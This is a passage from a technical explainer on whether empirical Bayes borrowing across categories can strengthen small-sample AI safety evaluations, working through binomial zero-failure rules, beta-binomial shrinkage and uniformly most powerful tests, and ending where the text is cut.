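# Borrowing data across evaluation categories: can empirical Bayes strengthen safety tests when each category has few trials?

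## What does it take to show that one category is safe?

In an AI safety evaluation, developers, government institutes or outside researchers try to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour and count how often they succeed. Most evaluation suites are divided into categories, each of which gets its own verdict. A category might cover one language, one hazard domain (such as fraud, privacy or violent crime) or one type of tool that an AI agent can use. Its failure rate is the probability that the system behaves unsafely on a trial from that category, where a trial may be a prompt, a conversation or a whole task. A safety claim states that the failure rate is below a threshold that the evaluator fixed in advance.

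Many categories have only a few dozen trials, which is enough for only weak claims. Statisticians with many small groups often borrow data, letting the results of other groups affect the estimate or verdict for each one. Empirical Bayes is a well-known family of methods for doing this. The question is whether a safety test that borrows can pass safe categories more often than a test that uses only each category's own trials, without also passing unsafe ones more often.

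### Why suites have categories, and why the categories are small

An average over a whole suite can hide a weakness in one category or language, so someone who plans to deploy a system in Kiswahili needs the Kiswahili result. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, almost two percentage points less than Claude Opus 5, and most of that gap came from one area, illegal substances. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes in which the safeguards of two models were usually slightly weaker outside English. Of the five harm categories, protection was weakest against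 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules.

Splitting a test suite into categories leaves few trials in each. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the add-on "skills" they load. Its 155 cases fall into six risk domains of 25 to 27 cases, which are divided into 30 finer categories of four to seven. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a second joint exercise by the institutes, with 156 tasks for each pairing of model and language, spread over fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants considered that too few for statistically significant findings. Vij and colleagues had 100 to 251 prompts per harm category. Some suites are much larger. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons,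 has 1,000 prompts per hazard category in each of two prompt sets, but the prompts are in English, come from hired suppliers, and don't cover expert attackers who adapt to the system's replies.

Trials of the more demanding kind take a lot of work to write. For *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote each adversarial prompt. Every prompt also needs a harmless counterpart and its own grading rubric of up to seven questions. Translation adds more work, especially for agents, whose tools must be translated too. The second joint exercise required about 1,200 translated tasks and 1,000 translated simulated tools.

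Grading adds to the expense. Human annotators in that exercise judged the agents' whole sequence of actions as well as the final answer. AI judges are cheaper, but Seah and colleagues found that the two they tried disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

Running an agent also takes time and money. The best figures come from tests of software skill, but a safety test with tasks of similar length should cost about as much. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs faster, allows eight hours per run and reports one run for each agent and task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and a range of $0.08 to $32 for a single task. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over a related benchmark at more than $2,200 for the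 most expensive model it lists. Developers have to pay again whenever they change the model or the software around it.

### A test for one category

Suppose an evaluator runs n trials in a category and observes X failures. If the trials are independent and each fails with the same probability θ, then X follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail.

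A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the evaluator rejects only if the data give strong enough evidence against it. For a safety test, the cautious null hypothesis is that the category is unsafe, θ ≥ θ₀, where θ₀ is the threshold. The category passes only if the evaluator rejects this hypothesis. If the null hypothesis were instead that the category is safe, running very few trials would make a pass more likely, because there would rarely be enough evidence to reject it.

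The test can go wrong in two ways. A type I error, the rejection of a true null hypothesis, here means passing an unsafe category, one whose failure rate is at or above the threshold. The probability of passing such a category is the false-pass rate. The evaluator caps this rate at the level of the test, α, commonly 5%. The other error is failing to pass a safe category. Power is the probability that the test passes a safe category. It depends on how safe the category is, since a failure rate just under the threshold is very hard to tell from one just above it. A separate test uses only the category's own trials.

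A sensible separate test passes the category if X is at most some small number c. A higher true failure rate makes a pass less likely, so an unsafe category is most likely to pass when its rate is exactly θ₀. An evaluator who controls the false-pass rate at θ₀ therefore controls it for every unsafe category.

The strictest version sets c to zero. A category at the threshold gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − θ₀)^n, and the test needs this to be no more than α. Taking logarithms, and turning the inequality round because ln(1 − θ₀) is negative, gives the zero-failure rule:

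n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − θ₀)

At a level of 5% and a threshold of 10%, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the evaluator needs 29 trials. If the threshold is 5%, it is 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59.

With fewer trials than that, even a result with no failures cannot support the claim. Twenty trials, for example, cannot show that a failure rate is below 5%. A category with a failure rate of exactly 5% would show no failures in twenty trials with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so a test that passed it on that result would have a false-pass rate seven times the permitted 5%. The case counts in SkillSafetyBench are too small to support even the weaker claim that a failure rate is below 10%. A domain of 27 cases with no failures would narrowly miss that threshold, with a false-pass rate of 5.8%. For a category of seven cases, a perfect score could show only that the failure rate is below 35%.

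The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate. After n trials without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand on medical studies in which nothing went wrong.

### Twelve categories with thirty trials each

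The running example is a suite with 12 categories, 30 trials in each, a failure-rate threshold of 10% and a test level of 5%. A category needs at least 29 trials to be able to pass, so with 30 it can pass, but only if it has no failures. The false-pass rate of this rule is 0.9^30, or 4.2%. Allowing one failure would raise it to 18%.

The rule often rejects safe categories. A system that fails on 2% of trials, a fifth of the permitted rate, passes only 55% of the time. The table compares the rule with a 46-trial test, the smallest that can allow one failure and still keep the false-pass rate under 5%.

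| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 30 trials, no failures allowed | Chance of passing: 46 trials, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 98% |
| 1% | 74% | 92% |
| 2% | 55% | 77% |
| 5% | 21% | 32% |
| 10% (threshold) | 4.2% | 4.8% |

If the true rate were 1% in every category, about three of the twelve categories would still fail to pass on average, and at 2% between five and six would. Adding sixteen trials per category would let many of these categories pass, but it would require 192 more runs for each version of the system.

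All these figures assume independent trials, but in many suites the trials are not independent. Prompt writers often produce variants of one template, and a system that fails on one variant will tend to fail on the next. Suppose the thirty prompts are three templates with ten paraphrases each, and the correlation between outcomes within a template is 0.1. In the beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for such data, a category with a failure rate at the 10% threshold then produces 0 failures out of 30 about 11% of the time instead of 4.2%. No one could detect this higher false-pass rate from the result alone. Anthropic's newest test of influence operations has this kind of structure, with ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. Kaur also warns that when red-teamers adapt each probe to the last reply, a hundred such probes make up one trial, because only a fresh start by another tester,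 or from another random seed, counts as a repetition.

Published suites seldom address these questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to the share of binary outcomes such as pass and fail, typically without confidence intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, and notes that there is hardly any guidance for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. So even without borrowing, the separate test is a stricter standard than most current verdicts meet.

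### Rare harms

A threshold of 10% may be acceptable for a nuisance, but it is far too high for help with a biological weapon. Lower thresholds require many more trials under the zero-failure rule: 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

Kaur asks where testing of this kind stops being informative at all. The analysis compares two hypotheses about a system, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate rp, with r usually set to one half. A clean sheet over n trials is less probable under the elevated rate, by the factor

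[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

This is a likelihood ratio, the number by which the result multiplies the odds that the system is the dangerous one. The further it is below 1, the stronger the evidence of safety. With 520 prompts and a choice between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77, which is weak evidence. Kaur calls the largest shift that any one result can produce under a fixed testing budget the evidential ceiling of an evaluation. If the budget is 100,000 independent trials and a clean result must at least halve the odds of danger, which is a modest requirement, no set of fixed prompts can provide enough evidence for harm rates below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons category has a rate that low, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

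A test that better separates dangerous systems from acceptable ones can get around the boundary. If a skilled campaign to elicit the harm would succeed on 90% of dangerous systems and only 10% of acceptable ones, then one campaign that finds no harm cuts the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 fixed prompts to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a laboratory would have to measure the first figure on a system that it knows to be dangerous.

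Kaur also audited eight published suites, the largest with 2,100 items. If a system's harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of them has. A system with that rate would give no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts 59% of the time, and none to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time. Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. The suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

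The audit uses assumed harm rates and takes only the sizes of the suites from the suites themselves, so it assesses test designs and does not measure how safe any system is. It also puts different kinds of test on one scale, including a multiple-choice test and a test for excessive refusals. Because it counts whole suites, it if anything overstates what they can show about single categories. SafetyBench, the largest suite, has 2,100 questions, with 300 in each of seven categories. If every answer in a category is safe, 300 questions are just enough to support a claim that its harm rate is below 1%.

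Borrowing cannot do much about harms this rare. Even if all 360 trials in the running example counted fully towards every category, observing no failures would only bound each category's failure rate at 0.8%. If borrowing helps, it will be with thresholds of a few per cent.

### The other 330 trials

Suppose that in the running example the Korean category shows one failure in 30 trials and the other eleven categories show three failures in total. Korean does not pass the separate test, which uses only the Korean trials, because a category with a true failure rate at the 10% threshold would show one failure or none 18% of the time. But an evaluator who saw the results for all twelve categories would probably not guess that the Korean failure rate is as high as 10%.

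Bayesian statistics represents that kind of background knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that states how plausible each possible failure rate is before the category's own trials come in. The prior matters a great deal when there are few trials. Suppose, for simplicity, that a category's failure rate is either 10% (unsafe) or 2%, and that thirty trials produce no failures. That result is about 13 times as likely at 2% as at 10%. An evaluator who initially gave the category a 50% probability of being unsafe would now give it 7%. An initial probability of 10% would fall below 1%, while one of 90% would fall only to 41%.

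A developer who wants to release a product has a conflict of interest in choosing the prior. Empirical Bayes instead estimates the prior from data, here the results of the other categories. The usual justification is exchangeability, the judgement that, before seeing the results, relabelling the categories would not change the evaluator's beliefs about their failure rates. An evaluator who expects weaker safeguards in Telugu than in English does not hold that judgement unless they adjust for the difference. How far real categories satisfy exchangeability is an empirical question.

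Exchangeability allows failure rates to differ between categories, and the less they differ, the more an evaluator can learn about one category from another's results. Borrowing is therefore attractive when each new trial needs an expert's prompt, a human grader or hours of an agent's time, because the evaluator has already run 330 trials of the same system in the eleven other categories.

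## How does empirical Bayes use the other categories' results?

If the categories are exchangeable, an evaluator can treat their failure rates as draws from one common distribution. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because it has one level for the trials within a category and another for the categories. Empirical Bayes estimates the common distribution from the counts and uses it as the prior.

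### The beta-binomial method

The beta-binomial model is the usual choice for results that are either safe or unsafe. On the lower level, the number of failures x in a category's n trials follows a binomial distribution with failure rate θ. On the upper level, the categories' failure rates follow a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1). Its mean is a/(a + b), and the rates cluster more tightly around that mean as a + b increases.

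The evaluator sees only the counts, so a and b have to come from them. Averaging the binomial probability over all the failure rates that the beta distribution allows gives the probability of seeing x failures in a category before anyone knows its rate:

P(x) = C(n, x) · B(a + x, b + n − x) / B(a, b)

Here B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) over θ from 0 to 1. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) derives this formula for AI benchmarks. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities across the categories to get the marginal likelihood, then chooses the a and b that maximize it.

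Suppose the twelfth category in the running example is the one under test. Of the other eleven, nine had no failures in their 30 trials, one had one failure and one had two. The marginal likelihood peaks near a = 0.38 and b = 41, but Beta(0.5, 49.5), which has a mean of 1%, fits almost as well and has rounder numbers. If that distribution is right, about 79% of categories will have no failures in 30 trials and about 2% will have three or more.

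The last step uses Bayes' theorem to multiply the prior density by the probability of the category's own result. Both are a power of θ times a power of 1 − θ, so the exponents add, and the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier test with a failures in a + b trials. If the twelfth category shows 3 failures in 30 trials, its posterior is Beta(3.5, 76.5), with a mean of 3.5/80, or 4.4%. The direct estimate, which is the category's own share of failures, is 10%.

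This pull towards the other categories is shrinkage. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the two sources:

posterior mean = [n/(n + a + b)] · (x/n) + [(a + b)/(n + a + b)] · [a/(a + b)]

The category's own 30 trials get a weight of 37.5%, and the prior, which counts as 50 trials, gets the rest. A category with more trials depends less on the prior, so 30 failures in 300 trials would give an estimate of 8.7%. Shrinkage can also raise an estimate, as when a category with no failures in 30 trials moves from 0% to 0.6%.

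The sum a + b, the strength of the prior, therefore determines how much a category borrows. Some methods set it by hand. *DIAG* (2026), which picks topics for generating mathematics training data, takes the prior's mean from the overall success rate but fixes its strength at a small constant. A strong prior chosen by hand can determine the result by itself. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares two simulated models, A and B, on one task with 200 questions where B is slightly better. Resampling the data leaves the comparison undecided. A hierarchical model correctly favors B, but its priors already put A at 50% and B at 52.5%, with as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task.

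Both levels of the model can fit poorly. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, find that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially for agents. A single beta distribution also describes a suite badly if most categories are nearly perfect and a few are terrible. Tironi and colleagues allow for such cases with a mixture of up to four beta distributions. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, find that when many tasks have success rates near zero, it is informative to add a separate share of tasks with a rate of exactly zero. Fitting these extra parameters requires many categories.

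### The normal version

Much of the literature replaces both distributions with normal ones. Let Z be the category's observed failure rate, σ² the sampling variance of Z, m the mean of the true rates and A the variance of the true rates between categories. Then the estimate is

m + w(Z − m), where w = A/(A + σ²)

When the categories differ by much more than sampling noise, w is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the category's own result. As those differences shrink, w falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the common mean. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimate A by taking the squared distance of each observed rate from its predicted value, subtracting the sampling variance, and averaging over the categories. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

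σ² is hard to estimate when failures are rare. The textbook estimate, Z(1 − Z)/n, is zero for a category without failures. That category would get w = 1 and no shrinkage, which would be justified only if 30 trials without a failure proved that it never fails. The category with three failures would get a weight of only 6% and an estimate of 1.5%. Using an average sampling variance for all categories fixes this. With the value that Beta(0.5, 49.5) implies, w is 37.5% and the estimate for the category with three failures is again 4.4%. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) pool the variance across groups because separate estimates from small groups can be inaccurate.

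### Shrinking towards a prediction

If an evaluator expects some categories to be weaker than others, each category's estimate should be pulled toward its own predicted value instead of a common mean. The regression version does this by replacing m with f(X), a prediction based on features of the category, such as how much text exists in a language or whether a tool can send messages as well as read them. Exchangeability then has to hold only for the differences that f(X) doesn't explain.

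Herlihy and colleagues build the shrinkage into the regression itself. Their features include an indicator for every group and further indicators for the attributes that groups share. They fit the coefficients with the lasso, which minimises

Σ (prediction − Z)²/σ² + λ · (sum of the absolute coefficients)

With λ = 0, the model can match each group's direct estimate exactly because each group has its own indicator. A very large λ removes every feature and gives all groups the same value. Cross-validation, which checks predictions on data held out from the fit, picks a λ in between.

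They tested this on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. They divided the patients into 32 groups by race, age band and gender, and nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients in an evaluation sample of 5,000. They treated the results on the full dataset, which combined the sample with about 69,000 other admissions, as the truth. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and an older shrinkage formula, the James–Stein estimator, were all substantially more accurate than direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Regression tended to do best in the small groups, while plain empirical Bayes was slightly better in the large ones. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as stated.

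Twelve categories can support only a modest regression. Fogliato and colleagues tested several language models at once and had far more subgroups, but found that most of their features added little. Their predictions depended mainly on which model was answering and how confident it was, and little on the content of the questions, which is closer to what separates hazard domains.

### Leaving the category out of its own prior

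So far, the twelfth category's prior has been fitted only to the other 11 categories. This is called a leave-one-out prior, and a suite with 12 categories needs 12 of them. Many applications instead use one prior fitted to all the categories, which is simpler but uses each category's trials twice, once to fit the prior and once to update it.

In a small suite, including a category in the fit for its own prior changes its estimate considerably. With exact rather than rounded best fits, the leave-one-out prior for the category with three failures is worth 41 trials and gives an estimate of 4.7%. If that category is included in the fit, its three failures make the rates look more spread out, so the prior is worth only 18 trials and the estimate rises to 6.8%. With hundreds of categories, including it would hardly matter.

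If trials in different categories are independent, a category's own result cannot influence its leave-one-out prior, so an evaluator can treat the prior as fixed when working out how often the test will make mistakes. The drawback is that the worst category gets the most favourable prior, because its own failures are left out. In the example, the other eleven categories have an average failure rate of 0.9% when the category with three failures is left out, and 1.8% when a category with none is left out.

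Fogliato and colleagues use cross-fitting. They split the subgroups in half, fit the regression to one half, use it to make predictions for the other, and then swap the halves. A subgroup's own result therefore does not affect its prediction, but it is still used to estimate A.

### Few categories, uncertain spread

Eleven categories with 330 trials in total are enough to estimate the average failure rate fairly well. They give far less information about how much the rates differ between categories, which determines the amount of shrinkage. The table keeps the total across these categories at three failures and changes only which categories they occur in. In each case, the evaluator fits the prior to the eleven categories and applies it to a twelfth with 3 failures in 30 trials.

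| Failures in the other eleven categories | Strength of the best-fitting prior | Estimate for the twelfth category |
|---|---|---|
| One each in three categories | Infinite | 0.9% |
| Two in one category, one in another | 41 trials | 4.7% |
| All three in one category | 6 trials | 8.5% |

In the top row, the counts vary no more than they would if all eleven categories had the same failure rate, so the best estimate of the spread in failure rates is zero. The prior then puts all its weight on 0.9%, and the estimate for the twelfth category would stay at 0.9% even if all 30 of its trials were failures.

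The middle row is hardly more reliable. A prior worth six trials has a likelihood 58% as high as the best fit, and a prior with no spread has one 65% as high. These differences are small by the usual statistical standards, but the estimate for the twelfth category would be 8.6% with the six-trial prior and 0.9% with the no-spread prior.

Maximum likelihood often estimates zero spread in suites of this size. If the true distribution were Beta(0.5, 49.5), it would do so in about 54% of suites with 12 categories and 76% of suites with five, counting those in which no category fails. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, describe the same problem in other fields with few groups. They add a mild penalty that keeps the estimated spread above zero. When maximum likelihood gives zero, their estimate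 is about one standard error above zero, which keeps it consistent with the data. The penalty prevents the absurd result in the top row, but it doesn't add the missing information, so the evaluator is again relying partly on a prior chosen by hand. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse-event meta-analysis* notes that Bayesian results are sensitive to that choice when there are few small trials and events are rare.

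An evaluator also can't safely pool the categories just because a test finds no difference between them. The 2011 post *avoiding boundary estimates in linear mixed models*, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces a complaint about medical reviews that do this. The test has little power, so a non-significant result is no evidence that the studies agree. Herlihy and colleagues had a similar problem with the diabetes data. They detected no variation between groups in the share of high-risk patients that the model missed, but the intervals were so wide that they called the samples too small for a conclusion.

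### Results on language models

Fogliato and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether borrowing improves estimates for parts of a benchmark. They used four small language models, far behind current ones, and datasets of mostly multiple-choice questions with between 40 and more than 200 subgroups each. They drew a sample from each dataset 1,000 times, each time estimating each model's accuracy in every subgroup and comparing the estimates with the accuracy on the full data. On the multiple-choice sets, the mean squared error of empirical Bayes averaged 30% below that of direct estimates and 20% below that of the regression alone.

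The gain was smaller when every subgroup had the same number of questions. It was 19% with ten questions each, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50. A suite with 30 trials per category is within this range of sizes. The regression alone did worse than direct estimates at 20 questions, and at 50 its error was about 50% larger than theirs, so the weighting by w matters. But empirical Bayes did worse than direct estimates on text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, with an error of 1.6 in the paper's units compared with 1.0.

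The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than direct ones. Their nominal coverage was 95%, but their actual coverage, averaged over the subgroups, was at least 90% in most cases. The direct intervals did reach 95%, so some of the narrowing made the intervals less reliable. It also matters that, unlike in the running example, there were at least 40 subgroups, which makes the spread much easier to estimate, and the target was accuracy, not a failure rate close to zero.

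The UK AI Security Institute has since released software for hierarchical models of evaluation results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and assumes that the domains' values follow a normal distribution. It gives the spread of that distribution a prior and averages over the plausible values, whereas empirical Bayes fixes the spread at its best estimate. The final intervals therefore include the uncertainty about the spread, which is a clear improvement when there are few categories.

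The prior on the spread then needs attention. In their first example, which has two domains, it puts 95% of its weight on a standard deviation below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, where failure rates of 1% and 10% are 2.4 apart. This did no harm there because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions, so the statistical model could still estimate the domains at 47% and 84%. With 30 trials and a handful of failures per category, the same prior would pull every category close to the suite's average.

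Luettgau and colleagues also compare their 95% intervals with conventional error bars, which show one standard error and so are about half as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. They report that their intervals are wider than these bars and take this as a sign that conventional analysis is overconfident. For the coding questions, however, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. Borrowing from other categories adds little here because there are so many coding questions.

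The third example in *HiBayES* is closer to a small safety suite. Four models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents, ten times. Most tasks either succeeded every time or failed every time, and a beta-binomial model fitted the results better than a plain binomial one. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide much less information about a category than ten different tasks would. *HiBayES* doesn't compare its estimates with known true values, but *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that when the amount of data changes, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort shift a quarter as much as estimates from resampling whole clusters. This is evidence that the hierarchical estimates are more stable, but a method can also produce stable estimates by shrinking them too much.

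*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn and Gray, is closer to safety testing. It applies a hierarchical model to adversarial robustness benchmarks and groups similar prompts, so that near-duplicates no longer count as independent trials. The mean absolute error fell by between 4% and 73%, so an evaluator could not count on a large gain in any particular suite.

Tironi and colleagues borrow data between tasks instead of between categories. They estimate, among other things, the probability that a system succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The counterpart in a safety test would be the chance of k attempts without a failure. The naive method raises each task's observed success rate to the power k, so it treats a task with five successes in five attempts as one that never fails. Fitting a distribution to all the tasks corrects this. They had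 80 recorded attempts per task as the reference and gave each method only five of them. With k = 60, the error, averaged over this target and a related one, fell from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points on one collection of competition mathematics, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on 3,600 graduate-level questions.

The fitted distribution lost its advantage when each task had at least as many recorded attempts as the target required. An unbiased count of the outcomes was then more accurate in all six comparisons. Estimates from small benchmarks were also uncertain. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. A second experiment used different wordings of a prompt as the units and estimated how much accuracy varies between them. With 300 observed answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the error was 3.7 points, against 8.5 for a comparable method. Both experiments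 estimate a property of the whole set of tasks or prompts, without judging any individual one.

### Average error and the single verdict

Most of this evidence concerns error averaged over many groups. The same is true in medicine, where *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which shrinkage substantially lowers the mean squared error across patient subgroups. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) describes empirical Bayes as well suited to estimating many quantities at once when a single measure combines their errors. But a safety claim is about one category, and the estimate for that category can get worse even when the average error falls.

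Suppose that eleven of the twelve categories have a true failure rate of 1% and the twelfth is exactly at the 10% threshold. Applying the Beta(0.5, 49.5) prior to all twelve reduces the mean squared error over the suite by 38% compared with direct estimates, a larger reduction than Fogliato and colleagues found on average. The improvement comes from the eleven safe categories, whose estimates become less noisy. The unsafe category's mean squared error rises by 20%, and its estimate averages 4.4%, less than half its true failure rate.

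Fogliato and colleagues warn against using their method this way. They write that someone who cares about only some of the subgroups should not minimise the average error over all of them. Their intervals also guarantee coverage only on average over the subgroups, which can mislead anyone who uses them to test a single subgroup.

A low estimated failure rate is not always enough to justify passing a category. For the category with 3 failures in 30 trials, the posterior is Beta(3.5, 76.5), which gives only about a 2% probability that the failure rate exceeds 10%. But a category whose failure rate is exactly 10% would show three or fewer failures 65% of the time, so those 30 trials alone are weak evidence that the rate is below 10%.

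## Can borrowing raise power while the false-pass rate stays fixed?

Borrowing cannot raise power for a one-sided safety claim about a single category, with one small exception. Suppose an unsafe category must pass at most 5% of the time, however safe or unsafe the other categories are. Then no use of the other categories' results gives a safe category a better chance of passing than the best separate test does. The proof covers every rule that turns data into verdicts, including empirical Bayes and hierarchical models. The exception arises because failure counts are whole numbers, and with 30 trials it adds at most about two percentage points of power.

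### The best separate test

A test of one category comes down to a list of the failure counts that earn a pass. Putting a count on the list raises power, because a safe category sometimes produces that count, and raises the false-pass rate, because an unsafe category sometimes does too. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistical testing, gives the best list for telling one unsafe failure rate, θ₀, from one safe rate, θ₁. For each count x, the evaluator calculates how many times as probable it is at the safe rate as at the unsafe one:

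(θ₁/θ₀)^x · [(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)]^(n − x)

The best list adds counts in descending order of their ratios until the false-pass rate reaches its limit. A count with a lower ratio would add less power for each percentage point of false passes. The table gives the ratios for 30 trials, a threshold of 10% and a safe rate of 2%.

| Failures in 30 trials | Probability at a 10% failure rate | Probability at a 2% failure rate | Ratio |
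|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 54.5% | 12.9 |
| 1 | 14.1% | 33.4% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 22.8% | 9.9% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 23.6% | 1.9% | 0.08 |

Zero failures go on the list first, and a limit of 5% leaves no room for one failure.

A different safe rate changes the ratios, but the lemma alone doesn't show whether it also changes the list. The Karlin–Rubin theorem shows that if the ratio falls with every additional failure, whichever safe rate the evaluator picks, the order is always the same and one list is best for all safe rates. Binomial counts meet this condition. In the table, each additional failure multiplies the ratio by 0.18, and for any other safe rate the multiplier, θ₁(1 − θ₀)/[θ₀(1 − θ₁)], is also below 1. Statisticians call a test that is best for all safe rates uniformly most powerful. In the running example, this is the zero-failure rule, which has the highest power at every safe rate of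 any test with a false-pass rate of 4.2%.

### Borrowing from data that are already known

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, applied this theory to trials that borrow from earlier ones. The earlier results are known before the new trial starts, so they are constants. An analyst can weight them in any way, including by how well they agree with the new data, but the method still gives one verdict for each possible new result. Every borrowing method therefore amounts to a list of new results that count as a success, and the Karlin–Rubin theorem already identifies the best list.

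In the running example, the twelfth category's leave-one-out prior was Beta(0.5, 49.5). Suppose the evaluator passes the category if there is at least a 95% posterior probability that its failure rate is below 10%.

| Failures in 30 trials | Posterior probability that the category is safe | False-pass rate if the rule allows this many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.996% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 99.91% | 18% |
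| 2 | 99.4% | 41% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 65% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 82% |

The category can pass with up to three failures, so a category at the 10% threshold passes 65% of the time. A category with a failure rate of 2% passes 99.7% of the time, up from 55% under the zero-failure rule. But a separate test that allowed three failures would have the same power and the same false-pass rate without any prior. To get the false-pass rate back under 5%, the evaluator has to require a posterior probability so high, such as 99.95%, that a category with even one failure doesn't pass. The Bayesian rule then gives the same results as the zero-failure rule.

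The same thing happens in Kopp-Schneider and colleagues' clinical example. Forty children receive a drug, and the trial should show that more than 20% respond. The separate test requires 13 responders, which gives it a 4.3% error rate, the chance that a drug with a 20% response rate passes. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues borrowed from the adults in five ways, including a hierarchical model and an empirical Bayes method that estimates how much weight the adults should get. At the usual cut-offs, borrowing lowered the requirement to 11 or 12 responders, which raised the error rate to 16% or 8.8%, respectively. When they tightened each method's cut-off enough to control the error rate, all five methods again required 13 responders.

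The result also holds for methods that borrow only when the data agree, though it seems more surprising there than for methods that borrow a fixed amount. A small trial can't reliably detect that children respond differently from adults, so the method can't reliably ignore the adult data when it should. The empirical Bayes method gave the adult data full weight whenever between 9 and 16 children responded, and a drug with a true response rate of 20% produces a result in that range about 41% of the time. In a safety suite, an unsafe category looks like its safe neighbours exactly when it has a lucky run of trials, so the runs that cause false passes also make the method borrow.

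An artificial method called "extreme borrowing" shows that a borrowing test can have less power than the separate test once its error rate is controlled. In the example, 30 of 100 adults had responded, and the analyst uses the adult data only if the children's response rate is exactly the same, which means 12 of 40. The posterior probability that the drug works jumps to 99.8% at 12 responders but is only 97.1% at 13. With a 95% cut-off, the error rate is 8.8%. If the cut-off is raised far enough to control the error rate, the drug succeeds with 12 responders, fails with 13, 14 or 15, and succeeds again from 16. This rule has an error rate of 4.7%, but if the true response rate is 35%, its power is 41%, compared with 69% for the separate test.

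### When the other results are random too

One objection is that the other categories in a safety suite are not historical data. The evaluator tests all twelve together, and repeating the evaluation would give different results for the other eleven. The evaluator might therefore be able to apply a lenient rule when those results are good and a strict one when they are bad, and still keep the false-pass rate at 5% on average across repeats.

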